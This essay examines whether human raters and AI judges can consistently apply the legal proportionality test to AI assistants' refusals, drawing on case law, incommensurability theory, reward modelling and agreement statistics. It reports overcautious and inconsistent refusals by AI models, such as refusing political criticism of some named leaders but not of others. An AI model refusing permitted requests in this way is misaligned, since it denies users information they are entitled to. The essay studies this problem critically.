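# Can human raters and AI judges apply a proportionality test consistently?

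## The test, the labels and what consistency means

Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a state had good enough reason to restrict a right. A judge asks a fixed series of questions about the restriction, which is unlawful if it fails any one of them. In the last question, the judge weighs the harm to the right against the good that the restriction achieves. Human reviewers and AI models can ask the same questions about an AI assistant's refusal to do what a user asked, and developers can train assistants on the answers. Such training makes little sense if the answers depend mainly on who gave them or when.

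The questions, in order, are these:

1. Legal basis. Does the restriction rest on a public rule, precise enough for people to follow?
2. Legitimate aim. Does the restriction serve a purpose that can justify limiting the right at all?
3. Suitability. Does the restriction help to achieve that purpose?
4. Necessity. Would a less restrictive measure achieve the purpose equally well? (Here a "yes" counts against the restriction.)
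5. Balancing. Does the good achieved justify the harm to the right? Lawyers also call this proportionality in the strict sense.

Evidence can in principle show whether a measure works and whether a milder one would work equally well. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experimental study of legal experts, therefore classifies suitability and necessity as empirical questions, and legitimate aim and balancing as normative ones. But necessity is also partly normative, because someone has to decide how much less effective a milder measure can be and still count as working equally well, and which of two measures restricts the right less.

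In *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*, Mathews (2017) applies the test to a hypothetical ban on heavy lorries on main roads during the day at weekends. The ban's aims, reducing congestion and improving safety, are legitimate for a transport ministry, so it passes the first stage. It probably passes suitability too, because it only has to contribute something to those aims. Necessity is harder to judge, and the result depends on how far the court defers to the ministry's view of the alternatives. Mathews writes that courts cannot avoid value judgments at the balancing stage.

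The order of the questions matters because courts use balancing only for cases that the earlier, more factual questions could not settle. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, points out that a court can stop once it finds a measure unsuitable or unnecessary, so it reaches balancing only when the right and the public interest really conflict. The government bears the burden of justification throughout.

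The necessity question in the list concerns only the milder alternative. The word "necessary" has a broader meaning in the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits restrictions on free expression that are "necessary in a democratic society". Under that phrase, the European Court of Human Rights considers the last three questions in the list more or less together. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which turns the court's free-expression test into written instructions for an AI model, likewise puts necessity, proportionality and balancing into one instruction.

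The principle goes back to German jurists of the late eighteenth century, and Prussia's Supreme Administrative Court, founded in 1875, made it a working rule. Mathews recounts that in 1886 the court held that the police could not make a landowner remove a post from the edge of his property, because lighting it after dark would have protected passers-by just as well. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later built the modern test in several steps. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace its spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, New Zealand, Israel and the World Trade Organization in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, and call it a dominant technique for deciding rights cases. Scholars often treat the United States as the outlier, though Jackson notes that American courts ask several of the same questions under other names.

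### From courts to refusals

Human rights law primarily binds states. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* extends its standards to AI developers through the UN's guiding principles for business, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, treats an AI model's refusal to write political criticism as a possible limit on free expression.

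Others had already used parts of the test. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, assessed chatbot companies' usage policies against the requirements of legality, legitimacy and necessity, and concluded that the policies did not meet them. Their think tank, The Future of Free Speech (2025), then gave eight models 512 lawful but controversial prompts and found fewer refusals than in 2024. It accepted that some restrictions are natural and asked whether they were clearly defined and proportionate.

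These projects assessed policies and counted refusals, but they did not apply the whole test to individual refusals. Doing so requires adapting its terms. The restriction is the refusal, and the right is the user's freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The aim is to prevent the harm the assistant is concerned about, and the less restrictive measures are the other responses it could have given. As with any restriction, the refusal must be justified, and the user does not have to show that they deserve an answer.

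The proportionality test is an imperfect fit for AI refusals. A court can fine a newspaper, whereas a user who is refused can still write the piece alone or try another assistant. But the Oversight Board argues that a restriction inside an underlying model can affect every product that other companies build on it. Raters (the people who apply the test and record an answer) may well disagree about how heavy a burden a refusal is, and that disagreement will affect every item they judge.

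### The councillor's divorce

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a satirical piece about a named local councillor's divorce, without giving a source for the story or saying what the piece is for. The assistant can refuse. It can leave out private details and make fun of, for example, the councillor's public record or the town's appetite for gossip. Or it can write the piece in full, including the quarrels and the new partner. Suppose it refuses, and a rater has to decide whether the refusal was justified.

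In this example, the legal basis would be the developer's published policy on private information, assuming that such a policy exists and covers the request.

Raters can disagree even about whether a refusal has a legitimate aim, which looks like an easy question. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an authoritative reading of the free-expression article in the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, lists respect for the rights and reputations of others among the permitted grounds. One rater may accept that as the aim of the refusal, while another suspects that the refusal is meant to spare the developer a controversy, which is not a permitted ground. The wording of the refusal will not show which rater is right because, as the Oversight Board warns, the reasons that models give for their output are not a reliable account of what caused it.

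On suitability, one rater may think refusing obviously protects the councillor because there will be one fewer mocking article. Another may answer that the user can write the article in an hour and that the local paper has already covered the divorce. If refusing only has to make "some contribution", as in Mathews's lorry case, it probably passes even on the second rater's view of the facts, unless the article would add nothing to what everybody knows. Giving both raters the same facts and the same threshold would resolve much of this dispute.

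Necessity depends on whether a satire without the private details would protect the councillor as well as a refusal does. If those details are the only source of harm, it would, and it would also give the user most of what they wanted, so the refusal fails the necessity test. But a satire about a divorce draws attention to the divorce even when it leaves out the private details. A rater who counts that attention as part of the harm will find that the satire protects the councillor less well than a refusal, so the refusal passes.

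Definitions of refusal also differ. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instructs an AI judge to count partial help as a refusal if it withholds the core of the request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a four-level scale (none, alternative, partial and full), where "alternative" means a safer version that the assistant chose and "partial" means a response that withholds some of the requested content. If the private details were the point of the request, the discreet piece is a refusal under the first scheme, which makes it hard to present as the milder option. Under the second, it could be either "alternative" or "partial".

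The remaining step is balancing. General comment No. 34 places a particularly high value on uninhibited expression about public figures and says that insult alone does not justify a penalty, but it also notes that public figures have rights. Two European cases show how much room this leaves for judgment.

In *Standard Verlags GmbH v. Austria (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered a somewhat humorous newspaper article about rumours that the Austrian president's wife was going to leave him. Austrian courts had ordered the paper to pay compensation. Nobody disputed that the orders had a legal basis and a legitimate aim. The judges upheld them by five votes to two. The majority held that idle gossip about a politician's marriage contributes nothing to public debate. The two dissenters thought that the article was aimed mainly at the society people who spread the gossip,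 and that the public in any case had a legitimate interest in the state of a president's marriage. The judges had the same file, but they disagreed partly over values and partly over what the article meant.

*European Court of Human Rights: Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (Voorhoof, 2022) describes the other case. Portuguese courts convicted a blogger for republishing cartoons that showed a councillor as a sow in lace stockings beside the mayor, drawn as a donkey. They thought the cartoons suggested an affair. The European court unanimously found that the conviction violated the blogger's right to free expression because the cartoons were part of a political debate and elected representatives have to tolerate more of this kind of satire than other people.

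The invented councillor's case falls between the two. The target of the satire is an elected official, as in the Portuguese case, but the subject is a marriage, as in the Austrian one. A careful rater who gives most weight to the office will find the refusal unjustified, while a careful rater who gives most weight to the marriage may not. Some legal theorists doubt that such a weighing has a correct result.

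A rater gives a step answer to each question and then an overall verdict. Two raters can reach the same verdict with different step answers. One may reject the refusal because the discreet piece would have been enough, and the other because satire of an official outweighs the embarrassment.

### What a preference label does

A preference label is a record that one AI response is better than another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers collect them: for qualities such as safety or tone there is seldom one correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The labels train a reward model, often a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to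 response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers fit the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

If three raters in four prefer the discreet piece about the councillor to the refusal, the formula fits best with a score difference of about 1.1 in the piece's favour. If they split evenly, the best fit is a difference of zero, and this pair gives the assistant no reason to choose either. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it will not match any one of them exactly. The score difference is the same whether the raters split over values or because half of them misread the request. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)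 cautions against treating preference data as the kind of ground truth found in a mathematical dataset. It notes that the labels are judgments made under instructions, often under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

A verdict on the refusal also provides only some of the labels. A rater who finds the refusal unnecessary, because the discreet piece would have been enough, has ranked the discreet piece above the refusal, but that doesn't determine how the discreet piece ranks against the full one. Leaving out the private details is also a restriction, though a smaller one, so the rater would have to run the test again to rank those two.

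### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can mean that a rater who judges the councillor item in March gives the same answer in May. A change in the question's wording may be enough to change the answer, even if the rater's views on satire and privacy stay the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of two principles, that AI should be honest and that AI should not deceive users. The paper treats them as logically equivalent, yet people may endorse them at different rates. Raters could likewise give inconsistent answers to "Was the refusal justified?" and "Should the assistant have written the piece?"

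Consistency can also mean that different raters give the same answer to one item. The Oversight Board had two reviewers independently label each of 390 model responses as a refusal or not. They agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But their task was much easier than judging whether a refusal was justified. They had definitions tailored to each type of prompt, and most refusals were short and explicit.

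Finally, consistency can mean that like cases get like treatment. The Board found models that cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the leader was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III without mentioning any such policy. Similarly, a rater might excuse the refusal when the councillor belongs to their own party and condemn it when the councillor belongs to the other. That rater may still give identical answers in March and May, and agree with every colleague who shares their politics. Only a comparison across matched items would reveal the problem, and whoever builds the items must first decide which differences ought to matter. The councillor's party presumably should not matter, but whether the councillor campaigned on family values perhaps should, since the Austrian newspaper relied on a similar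 point about the president.

Reliability is the degree to which judgments of the same item agree, whether one rater judges it twice or several raters judge it independently. Validity is the degree to which the judgments measure what they are meant to measure, here whether the refusal was proportionate. Low reliability limits validity, because judgments that vary at random cannot closely track proportionality. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. A team that marked every refusal as justified whenever the request named a real person would be extremely reliable, but it would be measuring only whether a real person was named.

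Validity is easier to check for the factual questions than for balancing. If the local paper had already printed every detail of the divorce, an outsider can show that a rater who assumed the details were secret was wrong. For balancing, the main check available is the judgment of other people, such as experienced judges or a larger panel, so it matters how well those people agree with one another.

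## Whether the final weighing has an answer to agree on

In *Bendix v. Midwesco* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that in effect denied many out-of-state companies the usual time limit on lawsuits against them. The majority weighed the law's burden on interstate trade against Ohio's interest in it. Justice Antonin Scalia voted for the same result but objected to the weighing, which he compared to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (Petersen, 2013) opens its survey of the case against balancing with Scalia's remark.

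Judges still make the incommensurability objection. Machín Mezher (2026), in *La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»*, reports that three American justices made it in a 2023 opinion that did not win a majority. Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court, dissenting in a 2025 case, endorsed the legal philosophers Timothy Endicott and Francisco Urbina's version of it.

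Raters reach the balancing question only when the more factual questions do not settle an item. If balancing has no right answer, two raters who disagree about the satire of the councillor's divorce may both have applied the test correctly.

Scalia's comparison could mean that rights and public interests share no unit of measurement. It could also mean, more strongly, that in many cases neither side outweighs the other and they are not equal either, so there is no true ranking. Or it could mean that even if a ranking exists, a judge cannot justify it to somebody who sees the case differently. These three claims need different replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values incommensurable when they have no common measure, and options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. Many writers use "incommensurable" for both, which tends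 to blur the first two claims.

### No common unit

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a constitutional lawyer, objected in 2009 that the proportionality test assumes "a common metric" for the two sides. Grégoire Webber argued in the same year that without a common measure, nobody can compare how badly a law interferes with one principle and how well it serves another.

The best-known target is Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, who holds that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expressed this rule as a "weight formula", which Ríos Carrillo (2024), in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, works through. In the simplest version, a judge grades both the harm to the right and the importance of achieving the aim as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and then divides:

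weight of the right = harm to the right / importance of the aim

The restriction on the right is unjustified if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. Three of the nine possible pairs give exactly 1, which is a tie.

| Harm to the right | Aim light (1) | Aim moderate (2) | Aim serious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1: tie | 0.5: justified | 0.25: justified |
| Moderate (2) | 2: unjustified | 1: tie | 0.5: justified |
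| Serious (4) | 4: unjustified | 2: unjustified | 1: tie |

Alexy says that balancing gives no result in a tie, so the legislature may decide either way. Anyone who adapts his formula to refusals has to pick a rule for ties. Alexy's rule would let the refusal stand, but if the refusal has to be justified, a tie presumably counts against it.

Suppose a rater thinks that refusing to write the councillor satire does serious harm to the user's freedom of expression (4), and that protecting the councillor's privacy is moderately important (2). Dividing the first grade by the second gives 2, so the refusal is unjustified. A second rater agrees about privacy but grades the harm as moderate (2), because the user can write the piece without help. The result is then 1, a tie.

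Suppose every rater grades the aim 2, and each independently grades the harm 4 four times in five and 2 the rest of the time. Two raters will both give the harm a 4 in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both give it a 2 in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They will therefore agree 68% of the time and disagree almost one time in three.

The grade for the aim can also vary. If each rater independently raises it to 4 one time in five as well, agreement on the verdict falls to about 51%. If each instead lowers it to 1 just as often, agreement on the verdict rises to about 73%, because a rater who marks both sides down reaches the same verdict as one who marks down neither. Two raters then give the same pair of grades only 46% of the time.

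The full formula multiplies each grade by two more numbers, one for how important the principle is in the abstract and one for how reliable the factual assumptions are. Petersen objects that such arithmetic makes sense only on a ratio scale, where 4 means twice as much as 2. He argues that constitutional values can at best be ranked, so an arbitrary choice of numbers can decide the case. For example, a case might set a serious harm to a right of light abstract weight against a moderately important aim of moderate abstract weight, with equally reliable facts on both sides. If light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 4, the two sides tie, because 4 × 1 equals 2 × 2. If "serious" counts as 3 instead, the aim wins by 4 to 3, and if it counts as 5, the right wins by 5 to 4.

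The simple version avoids this problem, since any three rising numbers would give the same nine verdicts. But it still assumes that a "serious" harm to free expression matches a "serious" interest in privacy, which the critics doubt.

Veel, in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, and the legal scholar Christoph Engel have both tried to avoid the problem by comparing only how far a measure realises each value. In Petersen's illustration, a measure that makes the line 20% longer and the stone 10% lighter would pass. Petersen objects that this method implicitly gives the two values equal weight and needs percentages that nobody can supply. For example, he thinks nobody could say whether a film that mocks a religion restricts religious freedom by 30, 40 or 50 per cent.

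Alexy concedes that balancing cannot rest on reliable quantification and that numbers only illustrate the outcome. His account requires that people can tell greater interferences from lesser ones, and they can. Ríos Carrillo points out that imprisonment restricts liberty more than a curfew does, although no unit of liberty exists. He also imagines someone looking at two clouds, one apparently the size of a house and the other the size of a car, who knows which is bigger without being able to measure either. Virgílio Afonso da Silva, who defends balancing, likewise argues that critics wrongly infer "incomparable" from "incommensurable."

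The cloud example has a limit. Any comparison has to be in some respect, and clouds can be compared by size, but it is less obvious how to compare privacy with free expression. Alexy proposes comparing them by "constitutional importance". Ríos Carrillo allows that this may be a placeholder for whatever matters, but thinks that some such standard exists even if people disagree about its content. That disagreement could be a practical problem for raters. If one judges importance by the public good and another by respect for human dignity, they can give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other.

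Balancing may not involve measurement. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, distinguishes putting interests on a scale from "balancing" in the everyday sense of considering all the relevant reasons and making a moral argument about which should prevail. He argues that even a common unit would not always settle the matter. For example, a state may not kill one person to save five others with that person's organs, although lives are at stake on both sides.

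Möller also cites *Hatton*, a case about night flights at Heathrow, in which one panel of the European Court of Human Rights sided with the residents and a larger one with the government. He thinks a cost-benefit calculation would have made the case easy, because the economic gains were large and the few people who slept badly could move. He infers that the judges were instead asking how much noise the state could fairly impose. Möller probably exaggerates how easy the calculation would have been, since an economist could put a high price on lost sleep. But he is surely right that judges can argue about fairness without calculating costs and benefits.

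So the first claim looks true, and it is a reason not to ask raters how many times worse one harm is than another. But it gives no reason to doubt that they can say which is worse.

### No true ranking

Urbina goes further in his 2017 book, *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing*. He calls two things incommensurable with respect to a property when nobody can judge that one has more of it than the other, less of it or the same amount, whether or not there is a unit for measuring it. In the vocabulary above, this is mainly a claim about incomparability. He writes that a gain in one value cannot make up for a loss in another, just as a house does not become pretty by being very big. Stacey, in *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of the book, summarises another of its comparisons, that a judge who weighs a right against a public interest might as well try to rank great happiness against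 a modest quantity of blue paint.

Webber reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that there is more than one criterion. If one law achieves everything another does and interferes less, it is the rational choice. But if it interferes less and also achieves less, he writes, "reason cannot determine the choice". A rater faces this choice if the discreet satire, which leaves out the private details, protects the councillor slightly less well than a refusal.

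Möller replies that almost every policy involves several criteria, so this argument would make almost every policy a matter of mere choice and practically anything legitimate. He suspects Webber means only that cost-benefit arithmetic is impossible. Möller doesn't deny that some values may be incomparable, but he wants critics to say when they are. He adds that if two values were incomparable, a court should accept whatever the elected legislature chose. That argument would not support deferring to an AI developer, because developers are not elected.

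Lopsided cases are awkward for Urbina too. In 1997 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a duty on tobacco manufacturers to print health warnings. The duty interfered only slightly with their freedom to do business, and protecting public health was very important. Alexy treats the balance as clear, and most people would probably agree, although business freedom and health are very different values. Urbina answers that such examples rest on intuition alone and do not explain how anyone could put the two values on one scale. That is fair, but he still has to explain why the intuition is so much firmer in lopsided cases than in close ones.

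The case against a ranking is much stronger for close cases. It rests on what philosophers call the small-improvement argument, which runs as follows for the councillor item:

1. A rater compares the harm that the refusal does to the user's freedom of expression with the protection that it gives the councillor's privacy. After careful thought, the rater judges that neither outweighs the other.
2. Perhaps, then, the two are exactly equal.
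3. If they were, any improvement on one side would tip the balance, however small, just as a gram tips a pair of evenly loaded scales.
4. Now suppose that the refusal would also keep the name of the restaurant where the couple had their last quarrel out of circulation. The refusal protects privacy slightly more than before.
5. The rater still does not think that the protection outweighs the harm.
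6. So the two sides were not equal to begin with. Neither outweighed the other, and they were not equal.

The argument does not show why the three ordinary relations (better, worse and equal) fail. Urbina would say the two sides are incomparable. But steps 1 and 5 record the rater's judgments, and the rater may have missed a small difference, as someone holding two shopping bags would miss an extra gram. Machín Mezher partly favors this second explanation, arguing that in many supposedly incommensurable cases one side is better, or the two are equal or roughly equal.

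Another explanation is vagueness. Endicott (2014), in *Proportionality and Incommensurability*, compares a patch of turquoise with a patch of navy. If the turquoise is green enough, it is clearly less blue than the navy, but over some range of shades it is neither definitely bluer, nor definitely less blue, nor equally blue.

Endicott's legal example is *Quila*, a British case about a rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages. The rule would be clearly disproportionate if it deterred hardly any forced marriages and kept many willing couples apart, and clearly proportionate if it deterred a great many and hardly troubled willing couples. In some cases in between, he thinks it is neither true nor false that the harm is disproportionate, even for a judge who knows all the facts. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson,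 2017) defends the same kind of explanation for choices in general.

Endicott calls this vague incommensurability. He distinguishes it from radical incommensurability, which he finds in absolute considerations such as the ban on torture. A judge who respects such a ban does not weigh it against anything. Ríos Carrillo objects that a consideration that always wins has been ranked above its competitors, so it is comparable with them. The distinction matters more for a request for sexual images of a child, where a developer would want raters to skip the weighing, than for the councillor's privacy, which nobody treats as absolute.

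The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a third explanation, which Ríos Carrillo adopts for constitutional law. Chang thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On her account, a difference in value has a size and a direction. The difference favours the better option if there is one. Equal options have no difference in value, while options on a par have a difference that favours neither.

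To show that such options are comparable, Chang uses the creativity of Mozart and Picasso as an example. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad painter who worked in Picasso's style, though it seems hopeless to ask whether he was more creative than Picasso. Chang then imagines a series of painters, starting with the bad one, each slightly more creative than the last, until one equals Picasso. If a small improvement in one artist can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Picasso are comparable.

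This looks like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. Such puzzles depend on vague words, so Ríos Carrillo needs an independent reason to think that hard cases are not vague. He argues that a judge who settles a vague case by stipulation has not answered the original question of how the two interests compare. This is weak evidence that hard cases are not vague, though it may be a reason to wish they weren't.

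Supporters of parity also disagree about where it occurs. Da Silva limits it to Alexy's ties. Cristóbal Caviedes, who thinks parity makes balancing inapplicable, says it can arise even when the grades differ, and Ríos Carrillo agrees on that point. The grades reflect only how much a measure interferes with a right, and the kind of interference can also matter. A tiny inheritance tax, for example, interferes only lightly with property, but some people may find it insulting and others trivial.

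### No ranking that a judge can justify

Even if one side does outweigh the other in the councillor's case, a judge who says so may be unable to show it. The American scholar Alexander Aleinikoff complained that balancing takes place inside a black box. Webber (2010), in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship*, argues that proportionality "conceals more than it reveals" in reasoning about rights. Frederick Schauer, in a passage Petersen quotes, thinks critics who call balancing irrational really mean that it is unconstrained.

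Urbina turns this complaint into a dilemma. If balancing is a calculation, it would at least be predictable, but the calculation fails because the values have no common measure. Urbina accepts that balancing avoids this problem if it is open-ended moral reasoning of the kind Möller describes. But then the law no longer guides the judge, and people cannot know in advance what it allows.

Stacey argues that moral reasoning is no less predictable than the rest of legal interpretation. A constitution sets out a community's basic principles, and judges use them even to interpret ordinary rules, so a judge who reasons from them is somewhat constrained. Alexy requires judges to give plausible reasons for every grade, and points out that a decision can be contestable without being irrational.

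Both replies work better for court judges than for raters. A rater has no constitution to reason from and no earlier judgments to follow unless someone supplies them as guidance, and may record a grade without explaining it. Experiments can test whether legal training makes verdicts more predictable, and researchers have run some on legal experts.

Some critics would drop the final weighing. The German jurist Bernhard Schlink proposed that courts stop after necessity and leave value judgments to the legislature, which voters can remove. Petersen answers that legislatures tend to neglect minorities and listen to lobbies, so courts need some way to check them. Without the weighing, terrible measures could pass. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gives the example of shooting an apple thief, which would count as necessary if nothing else could stop the theft. Raters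 who stopped at necessity would also have to approve a refusal that withheld important political satire to spare somebody a trivial embarrassment, if no milder response prevented the embarrassment equally well.

Endicott accepts that judges sometimes have to balance considerations that cannot be balanced. He suggests that this power is not objectionably arbitrary when the law has good reason to give it to them. That may be a good defence of a court, because a dispute has to end somehow and a court has the authority to end it. A rater has no such authority, and the label "unjustified" is supposed to describe the refusal. A rater who finds no answer could therefore report a tie, if the form allows it.

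### What raters' answers could reveal

These views lead to different expectations about rater data, though their supporters did not write with raters in mind.

If every item has a true ranking and raters merely make mistakes, disagreement should cluster on items where the two sides are nearly equal. A rater who judges those items in March and again in May may well reverse an answer, but should answer lopsided items the same way both times. A small improvement, such as keeping the restaurant's name private, should slightly raise the share of raters who find the refusal justified, though detecting the change may take hundreds of raters. Better information and more time should narrow the range of disputed items.

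On the vagueness view, there is also a band of borderline items with unstable answers, but beyond some point more information will not narrow it. A ruling would narrow it by stipulating where the line falls. For example, if the guidance defines a public official's marriage as private unless the official has campaigned on it, raters who follow the guidance will agree on many of these items.

If parity is right, well-informed raters should say that neither side outweighs the other, deny that the two are equal, and stick to both answers after a small improvement to one side. If the form makes them choose, their consistency depends on how they do it. Chang thinks that a person facing options on a par can commit to one, which creates a reason for choosing it, or drift into one because some consideration happens to favour it. A rater committed to free expression would presumably give the same answer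 each time, while a colleague committed to privacy would consistently give the opposite answer. A rater who drifts might answer differently if the facts appeared in a different order. It is also possible for A to be on a par with B, and B with C, while A is better than C. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent that pattern, which complicates the use of ties as labels.

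Taken literally, Urbina's and Webber's position extends the problem to every item where each side has something in its favour, including lopsided ones. If raters still agree that tobacco warnings are proportionate, these critics would have to attribute the agreement to shared commitments or habits.

Researchers could look for these patterns, but a scale with only three coarse grades can hide small improvements even if the two sides have a perfectly precise ranking. Keeping the restaurant's name private will hardly raise the importance of the aim from 2 to 4, so a tie on the scale remains a tie. Researchers would learn more from a direct comparison of the two sides, with "equal" and "neither, but not equal" as separate answers.

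Disagreement would not prove the critics right, because raters can misread a request, assume different facts or run out of time. People also disagree about long multiplications, which have exactly one answer. In the Austrian newspaper case, the judges disagreed partly about what the article meant, which is not a question of incommensurable values. Even if disagreement remained after everyone had agreed on the facts and the meaning, there might still be an answer that is hard to find.

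Agreement would not prove the critics wrong either. People asked to match lines with rocks might well pair long lines with heavy rocks, and make much the same matches as each other, but no line would be longer than a rock is heavy. It is also not decisive if one rater gives the same answer each time. Webber, following the philosopher John Finnis, argues that people become attached to a choice once they have made it and then believe that reason dictated it, so a rater could repeat an arbitrary verdict for years.

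The form's design can also produce agreement. In the earlier example, two raters agreed 68% of the time when "tie" was an option. Suppose the form offers only "justified" and "unjustified", and raters who see a tie toss a coin. Each rater now answers "unjustified" 90% of the time, and two raters agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), although their views of the refusal have not changed.

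## Measuring agreement on a test with several steps

The raters who tossed a coin at every tie agreed on 82% of their verdicts, but two people who never read the items and each answered "unjustified" at random 90% of the time would agree just as often on average. Statisticians have devised many measures that account for chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, mention a comparison of 43 of them, but a team of raters rarely needs more than the four below.

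### Four measures

Percentage agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across questions, and Artstein and Poesio give two reasons for this in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. First, people who guess will agree half the time if there are two possible answers and a third of the time if there are three, so adding a "tie" option can lower the figure even if the raters are just as careful. Second, guessers agree more often when one answer is much more common than the others.

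Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that two raters achieve. Suppose two raters judge 100 refusals (the numbers are from Artstein and Poesio, whose raters were classifying sentences). Both find 50 refusals unjustified, both find 20 justified, and they split on the other 30, so observed agreement is 70%. The first rater said "unjustified" 70 times and the second 60 times. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "unjustified" on 42% of items (0.7 × 0.6) and "justified" on 12% (0.3 × 0.4), so chance agreement is 54%. The raters improved on chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 46, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

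Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three raters split two to one on an item, one pair in three agrees. Fleiss' kappa also calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers, whereas Cohen's uses each rater's own frequencies. If one rater is strict and the other lenient, Cohen's kappa therefore counts some of their disagreement as expected and comes out higher. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect, because a steady difference in strictness is a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooling when the aim is to learn whether other raters would have produced the same labels, but find that the choice seldom changes the number much. In the example above, pooling gives 0.34.

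Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers answer yes or no on ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "no", so chance alone would make them disagree about 44% of the time. They disagree 40% of the time, which is only slightly less, so alpha is only 0.095.

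For yes/no answers on many items, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, but it can also be calculated when answers are missing and can give less weight to smaller disagreements. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers grade newspaper articles on a four-point scale, according to how strong a political challenger seemed. Alpha was 0.76 when smaller disagreements counted for less and 0.48 when all disagreements counted the same. On Alexy's formula, a difference of one grade can turn an unjustified refusal into a tie. So although giving less weight to smaller disagreements seems natural for grades such as light, moderate and serious, raters could get a high alpha on the grades and still disagree about many verdicts.

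Missing answers are common in a test that stops at the first failure. A rater who fails a refusal on necessity never reaches balancing, so agreement on balancing can be measured only on refusals that at least two raters passed on the earlier steps. Those may be unusually easy or unusually hard. Similarly, in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators first decided whether a text was stigmatising, and only the 19 items that all of them had flagged were suitable for comparing their views on the kind of stigma. Asking raters to answer every question, even after a failure, avoids the problem.

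All these measures assume that the raters worked separately. Krippendorff, as summarised by Artstein and Poesio, advises using at least three raters, choosing them by stated criteria, and giving them written instructions that do not change during the study. Colleagues who have discussed refusals for months may agree because they know what the project leader thinks, and a new team with the same instructions might not reproduce their answers.

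### How much agreement is enough

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) contains the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. Landis and Koch were comparing two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and they labelled a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary", but people who use the labels tend not to mention this.

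Researchers who analyse texts are usually stricter. Many follow a rule that Krippendorff proposed in 1980, under which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. He later described even 0.8 as a pretty low standard. A kappa of 0.65 is too low for even a tentative conclusion under this rule, although it counts as "substantial" on the more lenient scale. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes that many texts require 0.80. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". The Oversight Board's alpha of 0.964 for spotting refusals is above all of these thresholds, but few judgments about proportionality are likely to come close to it.

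No threshold suits every purpose, because some uses of the answers tolerate more error than others. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which Reidsma and Carletta found that agreement measures poorly predict how well a model learns from labels. A model could learn well from very noisy labels if the errors had no pattern, but had trouble with highly reproducible labels if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Careless raters with a kappa of 0.6 might therefore do less damage to an assistant's training than raters with a kappa of 0.8 who consistently excuse refusals that protect their own party's politicians.

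The estimate of alpha is also uncertain. Hayes and Krippendorff repeatedly resampled their data on the newspaper articles and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. They had only 40 articles, and a pilot study of refusals might well be no bigger.

### Lopsided answers

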